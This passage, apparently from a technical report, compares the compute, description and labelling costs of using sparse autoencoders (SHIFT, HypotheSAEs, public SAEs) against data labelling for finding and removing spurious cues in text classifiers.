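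SHIFT needs SAEs trained on the activations of the classifier's own language model, which takes far more computing. For Gemma-2-2B, an SAE with 16,384 latents for activations of 2,304 dimensions has about 75 million weights, and training takes about six operations per weight and token. Training one SAE for each of the 26 layers on the 1.5 billion tokens that Chanin used would take roughly $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ operations, and running the language model over the same tokens would add $0.8 \times 10^{19}$. A processor that sustains $10^{14}$ operations a second would need about three days in total.

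By the same estimate, computing the activations for a thousand biographies of 100 tokens each takes about five seconds, and fitting a probe to them takes almost no time. Three days on one processor is manageable, but larger dictionaries, more sites in each layer and bigger language models quickly multiply the computing time.

Training an SAE on less data would save money. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes an SAE trained on a hundredth of the data that others received. It preserved 97% of its language model's performance, about as much as several of the others did. But about 1,900 of its latents were active at a time, too many for a readable list. According to the paper's subtitle, good functional behaviour also doesn't guarantee reproducible latents.

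Describing latents costs less than training them if the user first selects which ones to describe. With HypotheSAEs, describing a latent cost under a cent without testing the description and about 6 cents with testing. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a model that predicts protein structures, using a language model to judge 141 latents cost $28.76, or 20 cents each. Only 17 were interpretable, so the cost per interpretable latent was $1.69. At these rates per latent judged or described, the 67 latents in SHIFT's longer list would cost between 50 cents and $14 to describe, and all 425,984 latents for Gemma would cost between about $3,000 and $87,000.

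In the Boltz-1 experiment, judging only the latents that recur in independently trained SAEs lowered the cost per interpretable latent to $0.33, but training two extra SAEs would probably cost more than judging all 141 latents.

Labelling examples is the natural alternative once the user can name the cue. In the table above, HypoGeniC's 72 million tokens cost $11.02, or about 15 cents per million. At that rate, labelling 500 biographies for gender would cost 3 cents if each takes 400 tokens, including the instructions. A person who needs 20 seconds per biography would label all 500 in under three hours. Inspecting SHIFT's 67 latents at three minutes each would take the same person more than three hours. Labelling therefore takes no longer than inspection, provided that the user knows the cue and can find or create the exceptions.

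The last drawback is a possible loss of task accuracy. On the biographies, SHIFT with a refitted head was no less accurate than a classifier trained on balanced data. Repairs based on a list of words or rules vary much more. In *UNMASK*'s tests, DFR on CivilComments lowered BERT's average accuracy from 92.6% to 91.0% but raised its worst-group accuracy by almost 13 points. On natural language inference, DFR lowered BERT's accuracy by 3.4 points and LEACE lowered it by about 15, neither with a worthwhile gain in robustness. The cues there included negation and shared words, which a classifier may partly need for the task.

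### When someone else has trained the SAE

Using a public SAE removes the largest expense, and an SAE used only to find cues doesn't have to come from the classifier's own model. Jiang and colleagues used SAEs to interpret data, so they could run any text, including the outputs of other models, through a single reader model and its SAE. Someone with a BERT classifier could use the SAE for Llama 3.3 70B to look for cues in the training data, then delete the words that carry the cue or label the cue for DFR.

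An SAE saves more tokens as the number of questions grows. When Jiang and colleagues compared the answers of several chatbots, finding the differences with a language model took 2 to 8 times as many tokens as using the SAE. Most of the saving came from not having to read the answers again for each comparison, as the language model did. An SAE is less useful for one question about one small dataset.

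Ablation is less flexible, since the SAE must fit the activations that the classifier reads. Public SAE suites exist for Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 and other models, so a user can put a probe on one of those models and run SHIFT without training an SAE. Fine-tuning the language model can make the SAE fit poorly, as it did in the later layers of the reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B.

A borrowed list also lacks whatever its publisher left out. The SAE for Llama 3.3 70B has 65,536 latents, but Jiang and colleagues found descriptions for only 61,521. They suggest that the rest may be missing because Goodfire, the company that published the SAE, had removed many latents for harmful content. Someone who uses this SAE to check a toxicity classifier may therefore lack the latents they most need.
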